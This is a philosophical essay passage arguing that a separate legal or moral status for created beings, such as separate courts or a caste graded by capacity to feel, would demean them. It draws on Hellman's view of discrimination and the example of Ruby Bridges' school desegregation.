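Suppose that humans and created beings have separate courts, with the same laws, equally good judges and equally long queues. If the courts are separate because humans don't want created beings sitting in judgement on them, the arrangement demeans created beings, however good their courts are. Separate courts would also demean humans if created beings ran the country and separated the courts because they thought human jurors too short-lived to be wise. In a related argument about AI, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar claim that grading persons by how much they can feel would produce a caste system, even if everyone in it counted as a person of some sort.

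Separating the two groups does not always demean people. A gym might keep the 300-kilogram weights in another room, and a weightlifting competition might hold a separate final for humans. These arrangements have an obvious purpose connected with strength, so nobody would take them as a judgement about who matters. A separate court has no such purpose, because strength has nothing to do with assessing evidence.

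One difficulty with Hellman's view is that a separate status might seem harmless at first, because created beings would have no history of oppression. But people would already have ideas about manufactured workers and Frankenstein's monster, and the experiments on superhumanisation suggest that they may also underestimate the pain of anyone they think of as stronger than human. A second status would encourage them to see created beings in these ways. Under a single status, a created child would go to the nearest school, and most of her classmates would have little reason to care how she was made.

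Mistakes would also stay in living memory for much longer. In 1960 Ruby Bridges, aged six, walked past a screaming crowd to become the first Black child at a white primary school in New Orleans. She is now 72 and still talks to children about it. A created being her age could still be talking to children about it in 2350.
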